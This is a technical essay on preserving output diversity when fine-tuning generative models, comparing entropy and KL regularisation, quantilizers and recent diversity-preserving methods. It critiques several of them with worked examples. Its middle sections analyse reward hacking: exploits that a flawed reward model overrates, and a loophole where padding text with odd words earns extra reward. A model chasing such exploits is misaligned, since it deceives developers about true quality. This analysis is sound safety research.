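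The result assumes that the sampler has no memory of its failed tries. With memory, it could try left first and then right, which would take 1.1 tries on average and need no randomness. Eysenbach and Levine use the example of a doctor who prescribes one medication after another until the patient recovers, but a doctor who keeps notes wouldn't prescribe a failed drug again. The theorem is a better fit for a language model when a user presses "regenerate" and each answer is generated without access to the previous ones.

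Spread can also help a model find better answers during training. In a routing problem, many routes are valid but few are close to the shortest, and a model that concentrates its probability on the first valid route it finds rarely samples a shorter one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on problems of this kind with an added term that keeps probability on several answers. On text problems, the models scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

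### A reward chosen by an adversary

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock loses to anyone who notices. Randomness helps because the opponent can respond to the player's habits but not to the next move. Eysenbach and Levine prove a similar result for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus. With a bonus of weight 1,

$$E_p[r] + H(p) = \min_q E_p[r(x) - \ln q(x)],$$

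where $q$ can be any distribution over outputs. The right-hand side is the sampler's expected reward when an adversary studies it and then chooses the worst reward function from a particular set. The proof is short. The average of $-\ln q$ under $p$ equals $H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is smallest when $q = p$.

Their example has two actions with rewards 2 and 1. With the entropy bonus, the best sampler chooses the first action 73% of the time. The rewards the adversary can choose that hurt this sampler most are 2.31 for both actions, so it still earns 2.31. If a sampler always chooses the first action, the adversary can limit its reward to 2. Under the original rewards, however, the mixed sampler earns only 1.73 on average, so it gives up 0.27 for the protection.

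This adversary is odd. Since $q(x)$ is at most 1, $-\ln q(x)$ is never negative, so the adversary can only raise rewards, and it raises them less for outputs that the sampler produces often. The set doesn't include the original reward.

A KL penalty leads to a more natural set. The same proof gives

$$E_p[r] - \beta D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{ref}) = \min_q E_p\left[r(x) - \beta\ln\frac{q(x)}{p_{ref}(x)}\right].$$

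Choosing $q = p_{ref}$ recovers the original reward, and the worst case lowers the reward of every output that tuning has made more likely. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) describes these sets for KL and related penalties and how they differ from those for an entropy bonus. In the earlier example, where answers A and B have rewards 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities, the optimum at beta = 1 guarantees an expected reward of 0.620. At beta = 0.1 the guarantee rises to 0.931, but only because the weaker adversary can lower A's reward by at most 0.069. A small beta therefore protects only against small errors in the reward.

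The theorem does not imply that spread helps against every error in that set. A later paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021), works through a quadratic penalty, $-(x-c)^2$, where the adversary shifts the target by $\Delta$ and halves the weight of the penalty, and shows that the entropy bonus gives a guarantee against a range of shifts. If the quadratic penalty is the whole reward and the allowed range of outputs is wide, the bonus leads to a sampler with normally distributed outputs of variance ½, which earns $-\tfrac12(\tfrac12 + \Delta^2)$ under the shifted reward. The guarantee is valid, but a sampler that always outputs $c$ earns $-\tfrac12\Delta^2$, which is better by ¼ whatever the shift.

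Their experiments with simulated robots show where spread helps. In one task, a robot inserts a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the hole position that was worst for each trained robot. The ordinary robot always took the same route, while the maximum-entropy robot took many. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy robot succeeded, and with larger shifts both failed. In a puck-pushing task, only the robot trained with the largest entropy bonus withstood large disturbances.

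A further test on worst-case rewards is less informative. It scored each robot on $r - \ln p$, whose average is expected reward plus entropy. The maximum-entropy method won, which is unsurprising because it trains on exactly that quantity.

Spread can be more useful when someone can observe a system before choosing how to challenge it. Suppose an obstacle blocks one of four routes. A robot that picks its route at random gets through 75% of the time wherever the obstacle is. A robot with one fixed route also gets through 75% of the time if the obstacle is placed at random, but never if someone watches it and then blocks that route. Someone probing a chatbot for weaknesses can study it first in the same way, but an ordinary user with an unknown preference doesn't.

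### Serving several people

Eysenbach and Levine mention users with different needs as another source of uncertainty about the reward. Suppose 60% of users want a formal letter and 40% a friendly one, and the prompt doesn't reveal which. If each user sees one letter, a model that always writes formally satisfies 60% of them, while one that writes formally 60% of the time and in a friendly style 40% of the time satisfies only 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. Differences between users therefore don't make spread worthwhile if the aim is to satisfy as many users as possible with one letter each.

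The answer changes when each user sees two letters and needs only one to be right. A sampler that writes formally with probability $p$ then satisfies a share

$$0.6\left(1-(1-p)^2\right) + 0.4\left(1-p^2\right) = 0.4 + 1.2p - p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 0.6$, where it reaches 76%. With three letters, the best $p$ is 0.55 and the share is 88%. A program that always shows one letter of each kind satisfies everyone with two.

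Fairness can justify spread even when nobody selects among the outputs. Suppose 60% of users want formal letters, 40% want informal ones, and the model writes a share $p$ of letters formally. Each user asks for many letters over a year and values the service at the square root of the share that are suitable, so going from none to a quarter suitable is worth as much as going from a quarter to all. The total value is proportional to $0.6\sqrt p + 0.4\sqrt{1-p}$, which is highest at $p = 0.69$. If value were instead proportional to the share of suitable letters, the best policy would be to write every letter formally, and 40% of users would get no suitable letters.

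Both cases depend on value being concave in coverage, which means that each additional suitable output adds less value than the one before. The same is true for the chemist looking for new drugs. Suppose two families of molecules each have an independent 50% chance of working, and all the molecules in a family work or fail together. Testing ten molecules from one family gives an expected five successes, and so does testing five from each. But the chance of finding at least one drug is 50% with one family and 75% with two. A reward that scores each molecule separately and adds up the scores gives both plans the same expected total.

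If the model can find out what a user wants, by asking or from earlier conversations, it can satisfy each user with a single letter. The argument that outputs should vary because users want different things therefore applies only to differences that the prompt doesn't reveal.

### Errors in the reward model

A learned reward contains errors, so the highest-scoring output tends to be one whose score is much too high. Suppose 100 outputs are equally good and the reward model scores each with an independent normal error of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The top score will be about 0.25 too high on average.

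That overestimate does no harm by itself, since any other choice would have been equally good. If true quality also varies, with the same standard deviation as the errors, the top output looks 0.35 better than average and is actually 0.18 better, so choosing it is still right. The danger comes from rare outputs whose quality is greatly overestimated.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a weighted average of a true part and a spurious part. Under a KL penalty, the tilt then acts on both, and the paper gives an example in which tuning lowers true quality although the reward looked predictive during training. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reference model gives three kinds of output:

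- Ordinary outputs, 90% of the total, have a learned reward and a true reward of 0.5.
- Good outputs, 9.9% of the total, have a learned reward and a true reward of 0.9.
- Exploits, 0.1% of the total, have a learned reward of 1.0 and a true reward of 0.

The learned reward is exactly right for 99.9% of outputs. Yet at beta = 0.01, the tilted distribution gives exploits 99.6% of the probability, and the true reward falls from 0.539 to 0.004.

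Developers can try to reduce the error itself by averaging several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how quickly the result approaches what a perfect reward would achieve, assuming that the models' errors average to zero for every output. Averaging doesn't help if all the reward models overrate the same exploit.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits the damage even when we don't know where the errors are. Jessica Taylor proposed it as an alternative to maximisation in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantilizer ranks the outputs of a reference distribution by estimated reward, then draws at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the reference, and as $q$ approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring output that the reference can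 give.

Let $D(x)$ be the reference probability of an output and $Q(x)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Outputs in the top fraction have their probability divided by $q$, and the rest drop to zero. (An output on the boundary gets a partial share.) So $Q(x) \le D(x)/q$ for every output. If each output has a hidden cost $c(x)$ that is never negative, then

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \le \frac1q \sum_x D(x)\,c(x) = \frac{E_D[c]}{q}.$$

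A quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the reference's when $q = 0.1$, and at most 100 times when $q = 0.01$. In the example with exploits, the hidden cost is the amount by which the learned reward is too high, and this cost averages 0.001 under the reference.

| Sampler | Share of exploits | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.540 | 0.539 |
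| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.1 | 1% | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.01 | 10% | 0.910 | 0.810 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.001 | 100% | 1.000 | 0 |
| KL penalty, beta = 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.847 | 0.824 |
| KL penalty, beta = 0.01 | 99.6% | 1.000 | 0.004 |

The hidden cost equals the bound for all three quantilizers because every exploit is in the top fraction. Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee if we know only the hidden cost's average under the reference.

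Limiting the KL divergence does not give the same protection, because it averages the logarithm of the change in probability. Suppose a sampler moves 1% of its probability to an output that the reference produces once in a billion draws. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but the output is now ten million times more likely, and so is any harm it causes. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a much larger divergence, 2.3 nats, but never makes any output more than ten times more likely.

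A comment in the forum thread *explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing $N$ outputs and keeping the one with the highest estimated reward, which is easier and almost as good. An output can be kept only if it is drawn, so its probability of being kept is at most $N$ times its reference probability, and the expected hidden cost is at most $N$ times the reference's. This is the best-of-$k$ procedure with a fallible selector. In the example, an exploit is kept 1% of the time with ten draws and 63% of the time with a thousand.

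*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the benefits in the hidden part of the reward. Without one, the reference may look acceptable on average because a few outputs have huge hidden benefits, and a quantilizer may discard those outputs. If hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, only imitating the reference gives any guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee always comes from either imitating or maximising, rather than from anything in between.

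Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel far without falling. Maximising the flawed reward gave poor true performance on all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But simple imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers on two of the tasks, including video pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. On the third, the hopping task, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong.

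MIRI acknowledges that the method depends heavily on the choice of reference and works badly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the increases in probability multiply. If a program quantilizes each token separately with $q = 0.1$, each token can become up to 10 times more likely, and a particular 200-token text could become up to $10^{200}$ times more likely, so the limit has to apply to whole outputs.

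### Why variance does not correct a wrong target

Quantilizers usually keep some spread, but the spread isn't what limits the error. Suppose the reference is a standard normal distribution, the reward is the negative squared distance from a target, the true target is 1, and the learned reward puts the target at 3. A sampler that always outputs 3 has a true reward of −4. Adding variance 1 around 3 leaves the mean at 3 and lowers the expected true reward to −5.

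With a KL penalty of strength 4, the optimum under the learned reward has mean 1 and variance 2/3, and its true reward is −0.67. The improvement comes entirely from the mean, which the penalty keeps closer to the reference. The variance accounts for all of the remaining loss.

Staying near the reference helps only where the reference is more reliable than the learned reward. If the true target were 5, the penalised sampler would score −16.7, while always outputting 3 would still score −4.

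The same point holds for a quantilizer with a narrow reference. If the reference always gives one harmless output, so does the quantilizer, which is then harmless without any spread. A broad reference does force some spread, because the quantilizer can't make any output more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the reference. Adding noise to a sampler also increases spread, but without this limit, so outputs that the reference almost never gives can become common.

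### When concentration is right

When a question has one correct answer and the model gets one attempt, its outputs should have no spread. If the evidence gives one answer a 0.7 probability of being right and another 0.3, a model that always gives the first will be right 70% of the time. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its probability will be right only 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time. People often match probabilities in this way anyway. Eysenbach and Levine cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always did so, while rats almost always chose the more likely option.

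Arithmetic, looking up a date, converting units and extracting an invoice number are all tasks of this kind. So is any action a program carries out immediately, such as a payment or a database change, because nobody can discard the worse attempts. Users may also value consistency for its own sake, as when two employees ask about the same company policy and expect the same reply.

A varied model can still serve these users. A program can draw 20 answers to an arithmetic problem and return the most common one, which removes almost all the spread from what the user sees. Recovering variety from a concentrated model is harder. If the model uses a second method once in a million draws, a user would need about 700,000 draws for a 50% chance of seeing it.

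## Training objectives that keep several good outputs

Variety is hard to restore once a model has lost it, so developers who want it have to preserve it during training. Expected reward doesn't measure variety, and a KL penalty preserves only the variety the reference model had. Some of the replacement objectives researchers have proposed change the target distribution so that several good outputs keep a share of the probability, while others only slow the model's approach to the old target.

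### Sampling in proportion to reward

One alternative target gives each output a probability proportional to its reward:

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train a sampler to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. Equally good outputs are then equally likely, and an output with reward 0 is never produced. The method applies to outputs built in steps, such as molecules assembled piece by piece. The network assigns a flow to every possible step. The flow into each partial output must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into each finished output must equal its reward. The sampler then chooses each step with a probability equal to its share of the outgoing flow.

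Suppose a sampler's first step leads either towards outputs A and B, with reward 1 each, or towards output C, with reward 2. The total flow is 4, and 2 units go each way, so the sampler produces C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. A sampler that maximised expected reward would always produce C. The number of routes to an output doesn't affect how often the sampler produces it, because the reward fixes the total flow into that output.

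The expected reward under this target is $\sum_i r_i^2 / \sum_i r_i$, which can be far below the maximum when there are many low-reward outputs. With one output of reward 1 and 1,000 outputs of reward 0.01, the rewards add up to 11, so the best output has probability 1/11 and the expected reward is (1 + 0.1)/11 = 0.1. Making the probabilities proportional to the square of the reward raises the best output's probability to 91% and the expected reward to 0.91, but an output with reward 0.9 is then only 81% as likely as one with reward 1, down from 90%.

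The reward-proportional target also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Two outputs with rewards 1.0 and 0.9 get probabilities of 53% and 47%. If developers subtract 0.8 from every reward, the same outputs get 67% and 33%. The tilted distribution doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. When a program marks answers right or wrong, wrong answers have reward 0, so the reward-proportional target is an even split over the correct answers and loses no expected reward.

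FlowRL adapts GFlowNets to language models. According to Li and colleagues in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, it learns the normalising constant of a target proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ controls how evenly the target spreads probability across outputs. In the example with 1,001 outputs, $\alpha = 0.1$ would give the best output 95% of the probability. Li and colleagues object that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL and so may settle on one mode. This objection applies to how training proceeds and not to the target, because a flexible enough model has the same optimum under either order of the KL divergence.

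Nabla-GFlowNet, an image method, learns to sample from the pretrained distribution reweighted by reward, which is close to the target of ordinary KL-penalised tuning. The two approaches also gave similar results when Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore. Nabla-GFlowNet reached a reward of 0.557 and a DreamSim distance of 0.419, while GRPO with a KL penalty reached 0.550 and 0.415.

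### Scaling rewards by inverse probability

Sinha and colleagues aim at the reward-proportional target without a flow network. Having blamed collapse on the factor $p_i$ in the update, they divide each reward by the probability of its outcome. They write the objective as

$$J = E_{i \sim p}\left[\frac{r_i}{p_i}\right].$$

Taken literally, this objective gives training nothing to improve. The probabilities cancel, which leaves $\sum_i r_i$ for every sampler that gives each outcome some probability. Sinha and colleagues therefore stop gradients from passing through the denominator, so each update treats $r_i/p_i$ as a fixed reward. Write $R = \sum_k r_k$. The average scaled reward is $R$, and the softmax update for outcome $i$ becomes

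$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i} - R\right) = r_i - p_i R.$$

This is zero exactly when $p_i = r_i/R$. For the earlier sampler, with rewards (1, 1, 0) and probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the logits now move at rates 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6, so the rarer of the two good outcomes gains on the more common one.

The update is the gradient of $\sum_i r_i \ln p_i$. Sinha and colleagues write down a different objective, but they use a multiple of this sum, with the sign reversed, to prove that the sampler converges to the target. Because of the logarithm, the sum has diminishing returns to probability, unlike expected reward. Moving one percentage point of probability to an outcome that has 1% raises the sum much more than moving it to an equally good outcome that has 50%.

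The method, IPS-GRPO, estimates each answer's probability by counting how often it appears in a group of outputs. If an answer appears four times in a group of 16, its estimated probability is 0.25 and its reward is multiplied by 4. An answer that appears once has its reward multiplied by 16, unless a minimum probability $\epsilon$ caps the multiplier at $1/\epsilon$. The program therefore has to recognise when two outputs are the same answer. If all 16 outputs count as different, every reward gets the same multiplier, GRPO's normalisation removes it, and the method reduces to ordinary GRPO.

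HypoSpace is a suitable test because each question has a finite list of valid answers that a program can recognise. The model proposes causal graphs that fit some observations, three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above, or Boolean expressions that fit a partial table of inputs and outputs. Sinha and colleagues tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, with a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. They then measured the percentage of valid answers that appeared in its samples, averaged over five training runs:

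| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

The gains are large, but the result on causal graphs depends heavily on the settings. The 43.9% came from groups of 16 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, where answers that appear one to three times get a multiplier of 5 and more common answers get less. The method therefore stops any answer from dominating but does little to even out shares below 20%. Five valid answers at 20% each would already be an equilibrium, however many others the model had lost. With groups of 4, where the minimum never applies, the model found only 17.6% of valid graphs, barely more than with GRPO. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, it found 25.6% using groups of 32 and 42.2% using groups of 64.

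Sinha and colleagues also tested the methods on a grid with several equally good regions. In two dimensions, with four such regions, GRPO and FlowRL concentrated on one, while IPS-GRPO found all four and cut the error, measured as distance from the reward-proportional target, from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with 16 regions, the error fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. These figures are probably averages per grid cell, since a sampler with most of its probability on one of four equal regions would have a total error of at least 0.5. FlowRL's target gives equally good regions equal shares, so its failure in two dimensions must come from training or from Sinha and colleagues' implementation.

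### Equalising outputs above a threshold

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward so that the tilted distribution itself becomes even. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), needs a threshold $\tau$ for what counts as good. In each batch it picks an anchor $z$, the good output with the highest reference probability. Rewards below $\tau$ stay as they are, and every good output $y$ gets

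$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\ln\frac{p_{ref}(z)}{p_{ref}(y)}.$$

Substituting this into the tilted distribution gives

$$p_{ref}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = p_{ref}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta},$$

which is the same for every good output. The correction can be tiny. If one correct answer is 15 times likelier than another under the reference model, the rarer one needs an extra reward of $\beta \ln 15$, or 0.108 at beta = 0.04 and 0.0027 at beta = 0.001.

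The KL penalty subtracts $\beta\ln(p(y)/p_{ref}(y))$ from the reward of each output. For good outputs, MARA's correction cancels the reference probability and leaves $-\beta\ln p(y)$ plus a constant. MARA therefore replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus among good outputs and keeps the ordinary penalty for bad ones.

This target loses no expected reward when rewards are right-or-wrong, because all correct answers earn the same reward. If rewards are graded, it gives an output that barely passes the threshold as much probability as the best one, so the loss depends on where the threshold is set. For example, if the rewards of good outputs are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.0, their average is 0.9, which is 0.1 below the best.

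GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the replies "1" and "2". With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the required format. They also used MARA in the experiment on user conversations. No program can mark answers there, so they set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. RLOO, the baseline that MARA modified, is a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO. The test reward comes from a reward model that played no part in training, and the last column counts answers that differ in function:

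| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, ordinary KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues write that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality, "exactly as the theory predicts". The test reward supports the claim about quality, but the evidence on diversity is mixed. The outputs varied much less in meaning than before tuning and, with the ordinary KL penalty, slightly less than with RLOO.

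MARA's target may explain why variety in wording improved more than variety in meaning. MARA evens out probability over individual texts, and the same idea can be phrased in many ways. If one approach to a question has a million acceptable phrasings and another has a thousand, an even distribution over texts gives the first approach 99.9% of the probability. The correction also rewards unlikely wording. At beta = 0.01, a correct text whose reference log-probability is 100 nats lower than the anchor's gets an extra reward of 1. A model could get this reward by adding strange words that the checker ignores, and the KL penalty would no longer discourage it.

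### Two tests on molecules

Both teams also tested their methods on drug design, using reward functions called SYNTH and ALL-AMIDE. These combine how strongly a molecule should bind to its target with whether chemists could make it, and ALL-AMIDE restricts the allowed reactions. The baseline was REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method for generating molecules. The table gives the number of different molecules found with rewards above the threshold:

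| Task and threshold | REINVENT, Sinha and colleagues | IPS-GRPO | REINVENT, GX-Chen and colleagues | MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 | 6,569 | 6,834 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 | 5,433 | 5,635 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 0 | 20 | 1,098 | 1,235 |

IPS-GRPO appears to bring far larger gains, but mostly where Sinha and colleagues' version of REINVENT did badly. On ALL-AMIDE, their version of REINVENT found one good molecule, while the other team's found 5,433. Sinha and colleagues' limit of 5,000 reward evaluations on this task, half their limit on SYNTH, can't explain the difference, because the other team's version found its first 100 good molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. The two set-ups must differ in some other way. Part of the gain may also come from replacing REINVENT's update with GRPO's, since inverse scaling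 would have little effect if nearly every molecule in a batch was different.

MARA's gains were 4 to 12%, and the run-to-run variation was sometimes larger than the gain. GX-Chen and colleagues also counted molecules that differ broadly in structure. At the lower threshold, this count fell from 67 to 59 on SYNTH and rose from 35 to 36 on ALL-AMIDE. So MARA produced more good molecules but did not clearly increase the number of structural families. The number of families matters more to a chemist if molecules in the same family tend to fail together.

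### Rehearsing answers the model already knows

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, apply the penalty only to questions that the model can already answer. Their method, DPH-RL, starts by drawing eight answers to each training question from the untuned model. Questions with at least six correct answers (seven for Qwen models) count as mastered. On all other questions, the model trains on reward alone with no penalty. On mastered questions it gets no reward and only has to stay close to the untuned model. The total loss is

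$$L = L_{reward} + \eta\, D(p, p_{ref}),$$

with the first term computed on unmastered questions and the second on mastered ones.

When $D$ is the forward KL, the second term is, up to a constant, the average of $-\ln p(a)$ over stored correct answers $a$ from the untuned model, so the model keeps training on answers it gave before tuning. The corresponding target is the untuned model's distribution restricted to correct answers, which loses no expected reward on those questions. But the standard version stores only one answer per question, and a model that fitted each question separately would minimise the loss by memorising that answer. Any variety the model keeps must come from training on different methods for different questions, because all questions share the same weights.

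A second version uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its loss on a stored answer is at most $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or about 0.35, before multiplying by $\eta$, whereas the forward KL loss grows without limit as the probability of that answer approaches zero. A model trained with Jensen-Shannon can therefore eventually stop giving a stored answer with only a limited penalty.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries in SQL. They tested it on Bird, the benchmark that matches the training data, and on Spider, which has different databases. "Greedy" means always choosing the most likely token. The scores are percentages:

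| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Ordinary KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On Bird, forward KL had no advantage over ordinary KL at 16 tries. Its benefit was clearer away from the training data. On mathematics problems with many tries each, the average score was 60.4 before tuning on SQL, 52.4 after GRPO, 48.5 with ordinary KL and 61.0 with DPH-RL's forward KL. This is protection against forgetting as much as against mode collapse, since a model can lose a skill while its answers to the questions it can still solve remain as varied as before.

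Li and colleagues attribute their results to the type of divergence, but they gave the Jensen-Shannon term a weight of 0.2 and the ordinary KL penalty a weight of 0.01. At a weight of 0.01, the Jensen-Shannon version scored 68.1 on Bird at 16 tries, below ordinary KL. The two weights aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that the penalty's strength may be the explanation instead. Ordinary KL kept the model from learning well at weights above 0.02. A penalty applied only to mastered questions doesn't interfere with learning new ones, so developers can make it much stronger.

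The restriction must be loose enough for the model to improve. When Li and colleagues used every question for both reward and rehearsal, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, higher than before tuning, but the greedy score dropped to 57.4, lower than with GRPO.

### Matching a target within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* obtained its routing results with DMPO (distribution-matching policy optimisation), which adds a loss term to GRPO. The term compares two distributions over the $G$ answers in a group. The target distribution gives answer $i$ a share proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$, and the model's distribution gives it a share proportional to $e^{\phi_i}$, where $\phi_i$ is the answer's average log-probability per token. The added loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares. The paper uses this instead of forward KL because the gradient of the squared difference can't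 become extremely large.

Li and colleagues state that if this loss reaches zero, the model samples answers in proportion to $e^{r/\alpha}$. That is wrong for answers longer than one token, because the loss compares averages per token. When the shares match, two answers of length $n$ satisfy

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{n\,(r_1 - r_2)}{\alpha}.$$

If two answers have 200 tokens each and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with $\alpha = 1$ the better answer is $e^{20}$ (about 500 million) times as likely as the other, instead of 1.1 times. Equally good answers of equal length become equally likely, as intended. But if two equally good answers both have an average log-probability of −0.5 nats per token, one with 100 tokens is $e^{50}$ times as likely as one with 200.

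On image-based versions of the optimisation problems, DMPO scored 43.1% for solution quality against GRPO's 38.4%, and it beat GRPO by 2.0% on mathematical reasoning. Higher solution quality is consistent with broader exploration during training, but these scores don't measure how many different good answers the final model gives.

### A bonus for different images

Liu and colleagues add diversity to the reward directly. Their method, DRIFT, gives each image $x_i$ a bonus equal to its average squared distance from the other images in its group, measured on DreamSim embeddings:

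$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \lambda d_i, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\|e_i - e_j\|^2.$$

They claim that the bonus leaves the optimal sampler unchanged, based on *potential-based shaping*, in which a program scores every intermediate state and rewards each step by the change in score. Without discounting, the changes over an episode add up to the final score minus the starting score. If the final score is always zero, the sampler can't influence this total, so the optimum stays the same.

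DRIFT sets the starting score to zero instead. The final score is the diversity of the finished image, so the terms add up to the bonus $d_i$, which depends on what the sampler produces. The proof omits this because it has no separate case for the last step, where no later term cancels the score. The theorem also requires a score that depends only on the state, but DRIFT's score depends on the other images in the group as well.

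A small example shows the optimum moving. Suppose there are two possible images with rewards 1.0 and 0.9, at a squared distance of 1, and the sampler gives the better one with probability $q$. In a large group, the better image's bonus is $\lambda(1-q)$ and the other's is $\lambda q$. The totals are equal when

$$q = \frac12 + \frac{0.1}{2\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.2$, the trained model produces the better image 75% of the time and the other image 25% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.975. Without the bonus, the optimal model would always produce the better image. The bonus works because it changes the optimum, so the method would fail under an invariance theorem, which would keep the optimum the same.

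The bonus is less effective at preserving width within a single peak. Take the quadratic reward $-(x-c)^2$ and a sampler with mean $c$ and variance $v$. The expected bonus for output $x$ is $\lambda((x-c)^2 + v)$, which makes the total

$$-(1-\lambda)(x-c)^2 + \lambda v.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best output is still $c$, and the bonus only weakens the pull towards it. If $\lambda$ is above 1, outputs score higher the farther they are from $c$. Liu and colleagues cap the bonus for this reason, and because poor-quality images can have exaggerated distances. They also normalise reward and diversity separately, then add them with a weight of 0.5 or 0.6 on diversity. In the quadratic case the two normalised signals are almost exact opposites, so a weight of 0.5 leaves about half the pull towards $c$.

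DRIFT has two other parts. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a tight cluster of similar ones, which discards outliers, and it adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on PickScore, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the results were:

| Method | DreamSim distance | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.748 | 79.0 | 0.265 |
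| GRPO | 0.380 | 36.9 | 0.593 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 43.7 | 0.550 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 44.9 | 0.919 |

The abstract reports 3.88 to 81.42% more diversity at matched alignment and 14.38 to 56.45% more alignment at matched diversity. According to the appendix, each comparison uses a DRIFT checkpoint that slightly exceeds the baseline on the quantity being matched. But the percentages are averages over the baselines, and they are computed from a single DRIFT row for each model and reward. If that row describes one checkpoint, the comparison isn't matched, because DRIFT's reward in the table above is far higher than the others'. If the row combines two checkpoints, no single model achieved both a distance of 0.570 and a reward of 0.919.

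Diversity also improved most on DreamSim distance, the measure that DRIFT trains on. Averaged over the baselines for this model and reward, DreamSim distance rose by 36% and the Vendi score by 9%. In a fairer test of the clustered selection, where both versions generated 16 images per prompt, training on a cluster of eight gave a higher DreamSim distance (0.582 compared with 0.468) and a higher reward (0.730 compared with 0.536) than training on all 16. Adding noise to the prompt during training helped, but adding it only at generation made no noticeable difference.

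### Training on the best of several tries

Li and colleagues list pass@k among the measures that other researchers train on directly. For a single prompt with known correct answers, a model that always repeats one of them already gets the highest possible score, so pass@k doesn't require variety, though it seems to reward it. Rewarding the best of $k$ graded answers doesn't require variety either, because a model that always repeats the top answer gets the highest possible score.

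If $q$ is the model's total probability of a correct answer, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of $q$ multiplied by $k(1-q)^{k-1}$. For $k = 8$, this factor is 5.6 when the model succeeds 5% of the time and 0.06 when it succeeds half the time, so training concentrates on hard prompts and nearly stops once a prompt becomes easy. In the idealised softmax flow with two tied answers and one bad answer, the ratio of the tied answers falls as $t^{-1/16}$ under pass@8, compared with $t^{-1/2}$ under expected reward. Reducing the ratio tenfold therefore takes $10^{16}$ times as long, instead of 100 times. The model would keep both answers for any realistic training run, although the objective doesn't reward keeping the second.

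Pass@k does reward variety when the model can't tell which answer a prompt needs, as with the formal and friendly letters. Suppose two methods each solve some problems, the problems look alike to the model, and the first method is right for a share $w$ of them. If the model uses the first method with probability $p$, pass@k is highest when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

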